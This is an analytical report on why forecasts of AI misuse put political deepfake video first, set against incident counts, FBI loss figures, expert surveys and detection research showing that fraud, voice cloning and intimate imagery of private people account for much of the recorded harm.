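# Why forecasts of AI misuse put video deepfakes first, and what predicts which media do harm

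## What counts as a wrong forecast of AI misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to defraud a stranger, fabricate a politician's statements or make sexual pictures of a classmate. Since about 2017, when free software for swapping faces in video began to spread online, researchers, legislators and journalists have tried to predict which kinds of misuse would do the most damage. Many predicted that it would be realistic fake video of a public figure, released to swing an election or set off a crisis. Much of the recorded harm involved other media, including text conversations, cloned voices and fake sexual images of private people. Video did harm too, often in advertisements for fraudulent investments.

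On June 13, 2019, the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, AI-made fakes of real people. According to the transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the chairman, Adam Schiff, told social media companies not to wait until "viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". His leading scenario was a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. To show members what the technology could do, he also played a clip in which a journalist's cloned voice fooled the journalist's own mother.

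Three months earlier, someone had apparently used the same trick to steal €220,000. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the head of a British energy firm took a call from what sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company, recognised the slight accent and melody of the voice, and sent the money to a Hungarian account. Deepfakes did not end up influencing the 2020 election, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021).

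The theft is weaker evidence against the committee's forecast than it first appears. Schiff's scenarios also included fake audio of two world leaders and machine-written news stories. The evidence that the thieves used AI is the judgement of a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, who tried commercial voice software on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. Irakli Beridze, a UN official who commented on the theft, still expected fake video to be more useful to criminals. Whether the forecast was wrong depends on definitions that people in this debate often leave vague.

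### Text, image, audio and video

A modality is the form of an AI system's output. The four modalities differ in what the person making a fake has to supply.

Generating text requires the least input. A system needs only a written prompt, plus a few writing samples if it is to imitate a particular person, and it can produce messages, articles or a whole conversation. An image system works from a prompt or from a photograph that it alters. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that some apps put a simple interface on top of an image model, and that people, including minors, have used such apps to make sexual images of others.

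Audio deepfakes usually require a short voice sample and the words to speak. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes in campaigns may be detectable but will it matter* (2023) describes convincing recordings built from short snippets of a person talking. An older method, stitching together pieces of real speech, would probably have required many hours of recordings. Video deepfakes used to require footage of the target. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Digital Deep Fakes* describes an early technique in which software makes the face in existing footage copy an actor's head and mouth movements. Later systems can make video from a single photograph or a prompt, so the difference between the inputs needed for video and for other media has narrowed.

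A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The definition excludes text, so a count of deepfakes will miss fraud carried out through AI-written text. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual images or video of a person made or shared without that person's consent. It includes AI-made material, much of which also meets the definition of a deepfake.

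A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI. Weeks before the 2019 hearing, one cheapfake, a crudely doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, drew millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. Other examples, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), are footage from one place presented as footage from another, short audio clips spliced into video, and edited captions.

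The delivery channel is the route by which content reaches its target, such as a phone call, a private message, a paid advertisement or a public post. It is easy to confuse with modality, but the same ten seconds of cloned speech can go out as a public post that thousands of people hear and scrutinize, or as a phone call to one person.

### Mixed cases and how researchers code them

Real schemes often use several media in turn. The Guardian's *Deepfakes, cash and crypto* (2025) reconstructed one such scheme from leaked files of a call-centre operation in Tbilisi, Georgia. A British franchise manager, whom the article calls Mark, watched a video in which the broadcaster Ben Fogle seemed to recommend a cryptocurrency site. Mark entered his contact details, and a call centre rang and asked for £250. A fake trading screen then showed his profits climbing while an "adviser" chatted with him about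 her children. Within a month he had paid £27,000.

A careful coder could classify this case as video or text, or could decide that AI had no part in the stage where victims lost most of the money. The newspaper's headline uses the word "deepfakes". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, lists the case under a title about AI-driven scripts, and its description mentions celebrity deepfakes, fraudulent dashboards and callers trained in AI-driven persuasion. In the Guardian's account, the callers were people and did most of the persuading; one victim spent more than 135 hours on the phone with them. It is even uncertain whether there was a video. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fogle's lawyers never found the footage, and that the promotions often took the form of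 fake news articles.

This sequence is common. Stocks and colleagues quote an Australian regulator on a man who saw a deepfake interview with Elon Musk, filled in an online form, was given an "account manager" and lost $80,000. In *We exposed a global AI scam*, the British consumer group Which? reports that its staff signed up to a scheme that had used a fake Musk to lure people, and got dozens of phone calls a day.

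Researchers differ in how they count cases that involve more than one medium. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, assigned each of 499 publicly reported incidents a single output modality, with 62 classed as "multimodal". Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, took 191 cases from media reports and linked every tactic in a case to every modality it used, which produced 258 links.

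The rule for labelling media can change the totals considerably. Marchal and Xu (2024), in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, describe an online meeting in early 2024 at which an employee of an international company agreed to transfer about HK$200 million (US$26 million). Every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a computer-generated imposter. Under a rule that allows one label per case, this case would probably be "multimodal", and one of the largest video frauds on record would add nothing to the video count. Under a rule that tags every medium, it would add to both video and audio. The single-label rule therefore tends to understate video, which nearly always comes with a voice, while tagging every medium gives a minor one the same weight as the main one. Both studies code only what the AI system produced, so neither records the role of a human caller who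 completes the fraud.

Recording the modality and channel of each step (the lure, the conversation, the demand) separately would avoid most of this, but few published incident reports include enough detail to do so.

### Measures of harm

Even once the types of media are settled, "most harmful" has at least four meanings: the number of incidents, the money lost, the number of people harmed, and the effect on a public outcome such as an election or a market price. The cases below rank very differently depending on which meaning is used. One is that of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, which the law professor Danielle Citron described to the committee at the 2019 hearing. In April 2018 a deepfake sex video of Ayyub spread to millions of phones, by Citron's estimate, along with her home address and rape threats. Ayyub more or less had to go offline.

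| Case | Incidents | Money lost | People harmed | Effect on a public outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex video of Rana Ayyub, 2018 | 1 | None on record | One, severely | None shown |
| Voice-clone call to energy firm, 2019 | 1 | €220,000 | One firm, whose insurer paid | None |
| Tbilisi call centre, from 2022 | 1 | About $35 million | At least 6,179 | None shown |
| Fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | 1 | No figure | No count | Brief fall in US share prices |

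These cases look the same in the incident column. Catalogues define an incident as a single event, so an operation with thousands of victims can count as much as a prank. Catalogues also depend on what people choose to report, and Li and colleagues warn that sensational and familiar incidents, such as deepfake impersonation, may be over-reported. Their own dataset covers accidents as well as misuse, and they found malicious use in 198 of the 499 incidents. When the outcome was unclear, they assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been a mistake. Marchal and colleagues exclude accidents, so directly comparing text with video across the two studies would partly mean comparing chatbot errors with fraud.

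Financial loss is a firmer measure of harm, but it is hard to divide by medium, and by that measure the harm to Ayyub is zero. The FBI first reported AI separately in its figures for 2025, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau thinks those totals could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The AI label means that a complaint referred to AI, but it does not show whether the victim encountered a fake profile, a cloned voice, a forged document or a video.

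Counting people corrects for that, but it treats a lost £250 and a lost pension as equal. Most of the early warnings were about effects on public outcomes, which are the hardest of the four to establish because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the fake. The Pentagon image had an unusually visible effect. Share prices dropped and, as *Generative Propaganda* (2025) notes, quickly recovered. A single fake that changed the result of a close election could do more harm than a great many scams, so a low count does not by itself show that the forecasters worried about the wrong thing.

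### Ways for a forecast to fail

A forecast can name the wrong medium, as when the forecaster expects fake video and the attacker uses a cloned voice on the phone. Only a forecast that ranks media can be wrong in this way. Harm from voice clones doesn't contradict a prediction that fake video would also do harm, but a forecaster who told a government to prepare for video first may deserve considerable blame.

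A forecast can also be wrong about who will be targeted. Warnings about candidates and heads of state left out the private people whose faces ended up in fake pornography. In Knowable Magazine, however, Adam Dodge, a lawyer who worked with victims of domestic abuse, expected the targets to increasingly be non-celebrities, because an abuser no longer needed a real nude photograph to threaten someone and could make a fake one.

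A forecast can also be wrong about purpose. The fake Musk and the fake Fogle appeared in videos of famous men, much as the forecasts predicted, but the people behind them wanted deposits, not votes. Purpose varies within politics too. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) write in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* sorts cases by whether anyone meant to deceive, which separates parody and openly disclosed campaign material from lies. Without that step, a rise in satire would seem to confirm a forecast of misuse.

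Last, a forecast can describe the right threat at the wrong time. In 2019, for example, Beridze imagined a video call with a chief executive's voice and familiar expressions, which would leave the victim with no doubts. For years that looked like a poor guess compared with the phone fraud he was commenting on, but the fake meeting of 2024 closely matched his description.

Many forecasts are hard to score because they carry no date. Schiff spoke of "2020 and beyond", and no election can refute the "and beyond". Hwang (2018), in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, made a more testable forecast by betting that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections. After the 2024 elections, Diálogo Político (2025) called the warnings "overblown or at least premature". A warning can be premature without being overblown, and the absence of an event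 so far doesn't show which error was made.

A warning can also help prevent the harm it predicts. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disagrees with the Russia specialist Keir Giles, who had called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and argued that people had heard so much about them that nobody would fall for one. If Giles was right, the warnings look wrong partly because they made people harder to fool. That possibility deserves some weight, but a forecaster who relies on it too heavily could excuse any failed forecast.

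The Pelosi video fits none of these headings. It was a widely shared video of a public figure, so the forecasters had described the harm well, but they had overestimated the need for AI. Because it was a cheapfake, made without AI, it cannot confirm a forecast of AI misuse. It is still relevant to marginal uplift, which is how much an AI system improves an attacker's results over other available means.

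### Candidate explanations

Four explanations could account for which fakes do harm, and early versions of each were circulating by about the time of the 2019 hearing.

- Production cost is the money, skill and time needed to make one usable fake. An early article in Scientific American called deepfakes expensive and inefficient beside reused footage.
- Delivery concerns the channel: whom it reaches, how many of them, and how directly. Schiff blamed the reach and speed of social media, while GIJN points to automated phone calls as an advantage of fake audio.
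- Verification difficulty is how hard it is for the target, in the time available, to find out whether the content or the sender is real.
- Emotional force comes from the emotional payload, the fear, shame, desire, affection or greed that the content is meant to arouse. Citron told the committee that people tend to believe video and audio because both are so "visceral".

The call to the energy firm fits all of them. Commercial software could probably have made the voice. The caller reached a man with the authority to pay directly by phone, gave him an hour, and seemed to be his boss. When the thieves rang again later that day for a second payment, the reimbursement they had promised had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, so the executive became suspicious and did not pay. The failure of the second call slightly favours verification difficulty, since the voice was as good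 as before and only the chance to check had changed.

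## What did forecasters predict, and why did video come first?

About a year before the phone call to the energy firm, 26 researchers described something very similar in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech, send emails in the writing style of a victim's real contacts, and use chatbots that win a stranger's trust over a long conversation. A chatbot might "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". The researchers also included fake video of state leaders in a list of political dangers, but did not rank it above the others.

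Other forecasters did put video first, though few of them ignored audio.

### The warnings of 2018

Much of the reasoning in Brundage and colleagues' forecast was about labour and didn't depend on video. A generic scam email costs almost nothing to send and almost never works. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and writes a message for them, works better but takes hours of skilled work. If software does the research and the writing, an attacker can send tailored messages to many people, write in languages he doesn't speak, and target people who were not worth the effort before.

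The group considered only technology that existed at least as a demonstration or seemed plausible within five years, so their window closed in early 2023. They warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that outsiders might struggle to tell an AI-based attack from human work, which makes the scenarios hard to score. AI use is harder to detect in a well-written phishing email, which looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, than in a voice-clone scam, where the victim remembers a voice.

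Danielle Citron, who testified at the 2019 hearing, and Robert Chesney, another law professor, made the best-known case for worrying about elections. They posted an early version of their paper in July 2018. The published version, *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), bases its case on timing. It describes "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make a choice they cannot take back. One example is the draft in professional sports. If a compromising fake of a top prospect appears just as the draft begins, cautious teams pick someone else, and proving the video false the next day doesn't give the player his place back. Similarly, a fake aimed at an election only has to go unrefuted until voting ends.

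They concluded that well-timed fakes "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Like Schiff's warning about "2020 and beyond", this prediction has no deadline. When a fake fails, someone defending the prediction can always say that the fake was badly made or badly timed.

The prediction also covers audio. Of the eleven dangers to society that Chesney and Citron list, two involve audio alone, one involves audio or video, and the other eight involve something the public would see. The list omits text because their definition of a deepfake excludes it. They thought the "emotional punch" of fake video or audio might move people to act in a way that written words could not. Their footnote to that sentence is odd support for it, because it cites Pizzagate, in which a man stormed a Washington restaurant with a gun because of false online stories about a child abuse ring, without any faked footage.

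Their predictions about harm to individuals have held up much better than their election warning. They foresaw false kidnapping claims backed by fake audio or video, blackmailers who use fakes to extract real nude images, false product endorsements, and fake sex videos whose victims would mostly be women. They describe a man who made such a video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts.

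The most precise forecast of 2018 was a bet by Rebecca Crootof, a Yale law researcher, who wagered in June that a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes Wired as saying that the video had to draw more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, and that Crootof would win a Manhattan cocktail. No known deepfake met those terms, so Crootof seems to have lost. The bet measured views and did not test whether the video changed anyone's vote. It also counted only video, so a fake audio recording passed from phone to phone would not have qualified, however much damage it did.

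Crootof was also one of the 26 researchers behind the February forecast, and Chesney and Citron thank her for suggestions on their article. Three of the best-known warnings of 2018 therefore came from people who were talking to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

### A story with a date

Journalists illustrated the chokepoint argument with imagined election scenarios. Benson's *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election* sets its scenario at 2:00 p.m. on Monday, November 2, 2020. A video shows the Democratic candidate saying something unforgivable, Donald Trump shares it, and cable news channels feel obliged to discuss it. By the time newsrooms confirm that it is a deepfake, people are already voting, and Trump wins. BBC Science Focus' *Deepfakes* describes nearly the same scenario on the same date, but with the parties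 reversed. A fake video of Trump boasting about talking to the Russians helps his rival win.

Benson called this possible rather than likely. Others were less cautious. The British innovation foundation Nesta, for example, predicted it for 2019 in *Deepfake videos get weaponised*. Television writers had imagined it before most of these forecasters did. Chesney and Citron cite episodes of three American dramas from the spring of 2018, including one with fake audio of Trump and another with a sex scandal faked on video.

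The prediction continued to circulate after its date had passed. In August 2023, *Is That Real?* (McKenzie, 2023) reported a warning from political experts at the University of Virginia that operatives could swing an election by releasing deepfake attack ads at the last minute.

### Forecasts about text, crime and global risk

Some of the most consequential early warnings were about text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that continued a written prompt with fluent paragraphs, but held back the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and reported then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was mostly wrong about GPT-2, but its list was a good forecast of how people would misuse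 later text generators.

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) is often cited for ranking deepfakes as the worst AI crime. For the paper, about thirty people from universities, government and industry ranked some twenty possible crimes by harm, criminal profit, how easy they would be to commit, and how hard they would be to stop. The top-ranked category, "audio/video impersonation", included impersonating a child on a video call to elderly parents, using a fake voice on the phone to request access to a secure system, and faking video of public figures. The ranking does not place video above audio. Tailored phishing and AI-written fake news were also in the top group.

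In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) presents this as a ranking of AI-driven misinformation, but the Forum's category covers falsehoods of every origin and medium. A few weeks earlier, *AI is finding its voice and that's bad for democracy* (Quinlan), published on the Forum's website, had warned about audio instead. It noted that someone would build a custom voice in a day for $25, and that a fake recording of a Slovak party leader had appeared during the two-day media blackout before a vote. The Slovak case closely matches Chesney and Citron's chokepoint, except that the fake was audio rather than video.

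The table scores the forecasts that are specific enough to try.

| Forecast | Deadline | What would make it true | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A deepfake video roils a campaign (June 2018) | End of 2018 | More than 2 million views before anyone debunks it | Apparently wrong |
| Criminals impersonate people with synthetic speech (February 2018) | Early 2023 | One credible case | Probably right by March 2019 |
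| A chatbot poses as a real person on a video chat (February 2018) | "Eventually" | One credible case | Close match in the fake meeting of early 2024, though people ran that scheme |
| A well-timed fake tips an election (July 2018) | None | A result that would have been different without the fake | Can come true but cannot fail |
| People misuse GPT-2 (February 2019) | None | Documented harm from that model | Little sign of it by November 2019 |
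| Audio or video impersonation is the worst AI crime (2020) | About 2035 | More harm than any other crime on the list | Not yet due |
| Misinformation is the most severe global risk (January 2024) | January 2026 | No agreed measure | No fair way to score it |

The forecasts about criminals have held up better than the forecasts about voters, but they were also easier to confirm. One well-documented case is enough to show that criminals will use cloned voices, while an effect on an election is much harder to establish.

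### The dissenters

Tim Hwang, who had bet against deepfakes in the 2020 elections, made a longer case that year. His primer for NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies propaganda, introduces deepfakes as perhaps one of the most widely discussed worries about AI. In an assessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he made a fairly careful forecast that deepfakes would see limited use, and distinguished between types of attacker. Crude fakes would become easier to make, but detection software could largely contain them. Skilled attackers could build custom fakes and were the greater danger over time, but they would need to get data on the target, spend time training a model, and avoid leaving traces that identified them.

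MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* quotes Henry Ajder, who had co-written a report on deepfakes, as saying that "hype and rather sensational coverage" of political effects had overshadowed the cases in which deepfakes had already had an impact. In politics, he worried more that people would dismiss real footage as fake.

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) rejected three claims behind the wider fear that generative AI would flood the public with falsehoods: that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader. On quantity, they argued that supply doesn't limit how much misinformation people consume, since most people see little of it and the minority who seek it out already have more than they can read. On quality, they pointed out that image editing software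 had existed for decades without causing the collapse that people feared.

The dissenters look right about elections so far, but their doubts about political video were not predictions of fraud. Hwang and *Misinformation reloaded?* dealt with propaganda and misinformation, and neither told governments to prepare for phone scams that clone a relative's voice. Even specialists in financial crime were unsure. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted the first publicly documented cases of deepfake fraud and extortion, rated the financial threat at that time as low, and found that leading experts disagreed widely about how much it would grow.

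### What experts said after the 2024 elections

By mid-2025 forecasters had a year of major elections and several years of voice fraud to learn from, and they still ranked video first. Between July 2025 and March 2026, *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 54 people who work on the subject, asking them to rate how threatening each medium is for spreading disinformation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 6.19 for video, 5.91 for audio, 5.74 for images and 5.57 for text.

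These gaps are small for a sample of 54. The published standard deviations give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 5.9 to 6.5 for video and 5.2 to 5.9 for text, so even the intervals for the highest- and lowest-rated media overlap slightly. The order could still be real. The same people rated all four media, so comparing each person's ratings would be a more sensitive test, but Loth and colleagues report only descriptive statistics.

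The sample has other limits. Loth and colleagues contacted 454 people directly, with a response rate of 11.9%, but those people could forward the survey to colleagues, so the total number invited is unknown. Experts who were already alarmed may have been more likely to answer. About nine in ten respondents worked in Europe or North America, and none worked in Africa or Latin America.

The order changed when Loth and colleagues asked about particular subjects. For politics, respondents gave video 6.31. For health they rated text highest, at 5.80, with video at 5.13. For finance they rated audio highest, at 5.65. The intervals overlap here as well, so the differences are suggestive at best. (To illustrate the threat from audio in finance, Loth and colleagues cite the Hong Kong transfer, which was a video call.)

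The overall score for video must come from the separate question about disinformation "in general", because it is higher than the average of the four scores by subject, which is at most 5.8. It is also close to the score for politics, so many respondents probably had politics in mind even though the question didn't mention it.

Loth and colleagues also asked respondents to choose up to three urgent risks from a list. Most (78%) chose election interference by deepfake video. The next most common choices were cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfake imagery, at 46% each. The heading above these results gives voice-cloning fraud as the most urgent risk, but this is presumably a mistake, since the text beneath it has the numbers.

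The 78% needs care for a different reason. The list offered "election interference via deepfake video" and "audio-clone financial fraud/scams", but not fake audio in an election or fake video in a fraud. Unless they used the blank line for other answers, respondents who feared any kind of election interference had to choose the option with video in it. The result shows that these experts worry about elections, but it is much weaker evidence of which medium they expect to do the damage.

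### What researchers built

The projects researchers choose are also a kind of forecast, since people who build a detector presumably expect someone to need it. Shaina Raza, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, audited 438 papers from 2017 to 2025 on deepfake detection and argues that the field prepared for the wrong threat.

Raza searched a scholarly database with 40 keyword queries, which returned 13,159 records, and filtered them by topic, citations and venue. A program then looked for preset phrases in each paper's title and abstract, gave each match a weight from 1 to 4, and put the paper in the category with the highest total. Ties went to the rarer category so that they would count against Raza's argument.

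Of the 438 papers, 49 fitted no particular threat. The program classified 276 of the other 389 (71%) as public-figure video and 111 (28.5%) as audio. One paper was about sexual imagery of private people, one was about content spread through messaging apps, and none was about detecting fakes during a live call. Raza adds that almost all of the audio work tests software on existing recordings, which is of limited help to someone on a call with a cloned voice.

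Nobody checked the program against a hand-labelled sample of the papers. Raza instead shows that if every paper with a doubtful classification had wrongly gone into the public-figure category, that category's share would still be about half. This test covers only errors among the doubtful papers, so it would miss any that a rule wrongly put in the category without their being counted as doubtful.

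There may be such a rule, because the category is broader than its name. Papers go into it if they mainly use certain standard datasets, and several of those do not show public figures. Raza's list of ten benchmarks in the category includes three made with actors' faces and three made of still images. A detector trained on paid actors isn't clearly a detector for politicians, and it might help a private person just as much, although Raza found no paper that tested this. "Manipulated faces" would be a safer label for the 276 papers. The audit also can't show that researchers neglected text, because it searched only for deepfakes and related terms. And it covers few papers from conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where some of the work on victims appears.

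The broad result probably still holds despite all this. Even on a generous reading, two papers out of 389 is very few for sexual imagery and messaging apps together, since according to Raza the harm is concentrated there and in voice scams.

### Why video?

Raza gives three reasons why the field has not changed direction. The first is that researchers inherit benchmarks, the shared datasets they use to compare methods. A student who tests a new detector on a familiar set of face-swapped videos can compare it with earlier detectors and report a score that reviewers understand, while one who studies scam calls has to build a dataset, justify it, and find something to compare the results with. Of 13 widely used benchmarks, Raza counts ten for manipulated faces, three for combined audio and video, and none for sexual imagery of private people or live calls.

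Second, the most relevant data is often impossible to share. Researchers can share face-swaps of celebrities and actors fairly easily, but they can't circulate intimate images of victims or lawfully collect AI-made sexual images of children. Recordings of scam calls are held by telephone companies and police.

Both reasons are plausible, but they do more to explain why the emphasis on video lasted than why it began. The first large face-swap benchmark dates from 2019, after Chesney and Citron had posted their draft, and legal limits on data don't prevent anyone from writing a forecast.

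Raza's remaining reason, salience, could also explain how the focus on video began. Salience is how easily a threat comes to mind, regardless of how often it occurs. One fake video of a head of state brings international coverage, hearings and funding calls, while thousands of scam calls get one line in an annual report. Raza argues that researchers follow the coverage. The name "deepfake" came from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography of celebrities in late 2017, so the standard example was a video of a famous person from the start.

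Psychologists have good evidence that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which is called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, played people lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, about four in five chose the one with the famous names, which had fewer. A forecaster who remembers deepfakes because famous people were in them could similarly overestimate how common they are.

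A related error may make the election-eve story seem more likely. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked some professional forecasters at a 1982 conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, since it includes it, but the added detail made it easier to believe, and the average estimate for it was more than three times as high.

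The deepfake story has at least four steps: someone makes a convincing fake, it reaches a mass audience within a day, nobody disproves it in time, and enough voters in the right places change their minds. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how a story can be unlikely even when each step seems reasonable.

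There is weaker evidence that vivid presentation makes information more persuasive. Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found little support for it. Memorable cases can make forecasters misjudge what is common even if video is no better than text at changing minds.

Neither Raza nor Loth and colleagues tested whether availability shaped forecasts of AI misuse. Raza did not measure press coverage or compare it with the number of papers. In the survey, the general score for video tracks the score for politics, which is consistent with availability. Availability would also predict the switch to audio for finance, where voice scams are the famous cases, although that switch suggests the experts were not fixed on video. Because availability fits both results, testing it requires a separate measure of what came to mind for the experts.

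Other explanations don't assume that forecasters made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues distinguished attacks that AI would make cheaper from those it would make possible for the first time. Phishing emails and phone impostors were old problems in 2018, but realistic fake video of a specific person was close to new, so anyone asked what AI would change had a good reason to mention it. Forecasters may also have put election video first because the stakes were high, even if they thought it fairly unlikely. The survey couldn't show whether they did, because it asked how "threatening" something was, which combines probability and severity.

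A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show a random half of the forecasters a news story about a political deepfake, then ask all of them to estimate the probability and severity of each combination of medium and purpose, including audio in elections and video in fraud. If the story raised only the probabilities for political video, availability would be influencing the forecasts. If forecasters who had not seen the story already rated political video as improbable but very severe, they would have deliberately put it first because of its severity.

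## Which kinds of AI output have done the most harm?

The answer depends on the measure. Text accounts for the most reported incidents, but images slightly outnumber text in cases of deliberate misuse. Among fakes of real adults, video, audio and images appear in similar numbers of incidents. Investment fraud causes far larger financial losses than any other AI-related crime in the FBI's figures, but it can combine written chat with fake video and cloned voices, and the FBI doesn't record which of them persuaded the victim to pay.

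### Counts of incidents

Text was by far the most common medium in the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues coded, with 219 incidents, compared with 93 for images, 76 for video and 49 for audio. The other 62 were multimodal. Even if all 62 involved video, video would reach only 138, so text would still lead in this dataset. The order of the other media is less certain, because those 62 incidents could put video ahead of images.

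Much of text's lead has little to do with attackers. Malicious use was the most common cause of incidents for every medium except text. For text, Li and colleagues point to hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact. In some incidents, for example, someone submitted AI-invented material to a court.

Hallucination can't explain the whole lead, however. Li and colleagues recorded it in 56 incidents across all media, so it was involved in at most about a quarter of the text incidents. Many of the others probably concern the use of people's work as training data (86 incidents across all media) or undisclosed and unwelcome uses of AI, such as students cheating (80). Their results do not show how the 198 malicious incidents divide among the media, but someone could work this out from their appendix, which lists the codes for every incident. That breakdown would be a better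 guide to misuse than the totals.

Marchal and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out accidents. Their 191 cases date from January 2023 to March 2024, when convincing video was harder to make, so they are better evidence about that period than about today. Of the 258 links they drew between a tactic and a medium, 86 involved images, 78 text, 51 audio and 43 video. The text links cover much more than fraud and propaganda. Almost a third of them (24) involved using AI to produce or spread material in bulk, including filling Amazon and Etsy with cheap AI-written books and product ads.

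Three of the tactics in their data depict a real adult: impersonation, other uses of a person's likeness, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Counting only these gives 34 links for video, 31 for audio, 27 for images and 8 for text. The gaps between the first three are too small to mean much, but text, a close second in the full count, is a distant last here. The forecasters' emphasis on video looks less strange if the question is which media people use to fake other people.

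| Medium | All incidents, including errors (Li and colleagues) | All misuse, 2023–24 (Marchal and colleagues) | Misuse depicting a real adult (same data) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 219 | 78 | 8 |
| Image | 93 | 86 | 27 |
| Video | 76 | 43 | 34 |
| Audio | 49 | 51 | 31 |
| Multimodal | 62 | Counted under each medium | Counted under each medium |
| Total | 499 | 258 | 100 |

Within this group, impersonation on its own involved audio more often than video, by 28 to 21. Marchal and colleagues linked it to fraud 22 times and to influencing public opinion 20 times, so political impersonation was a fairly common form of misuse, whatever its effects.

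Larger datasets appeared in 2026, but they sort incidents by kind of harm rather than by medium. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) covers 1,126 incidents involving generative AI, and its largest groups are disinformation and hallucination, impersonation and fraud, and damage to reputation or dignity. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and found that the most common harms were harm to dignity, harm to how others see the child, and psychological harm. A scammer can impersonate someone in any of the four media, so these categories can't be used to rank the media by harm.

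The larger totals don't show that harm has grown, either. Of the incidents that Jiao and colleagues coded, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Li and colleagues had left that monitor out because it gathers reports automatically and defines an incident more broadly.

A newer count by medium should be fairly easy to make. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used AI models to label 1,901 incidents by risk type, with a supporting quotation for every label, and compared a sample with a human coder's labels. The same method could record the medium used at each step of a scheme, where news reports give enough detail.

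### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893.3 million. These were 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

The table breaks down the complaints and losses by type of crime. Business email compromise is a fraud in which criminals take over or imitate a business contact's account to redirect a payment.

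| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,200 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
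| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $1,900 |
| All other listed types | 4,587 | $80.8 million | $17,600 |
| In the total but under no listed type | 8,868 | $94.8 million | $10,700 |
| Total | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $39,900 |

The listed types add up to only 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million. According to the FBI, each complaint has exactly one crime type, and the AI label is available only after someone has selected a type, so the columns should add up to the totals. The notes on the data don't explain the gap. In the FBI's table for all complaints, about 24% also fall under no listed type, compared with 40% here.

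The gap doesn't affect the main result. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-related losses if none of the missing money belongs to it, and for 81% if all of it does.

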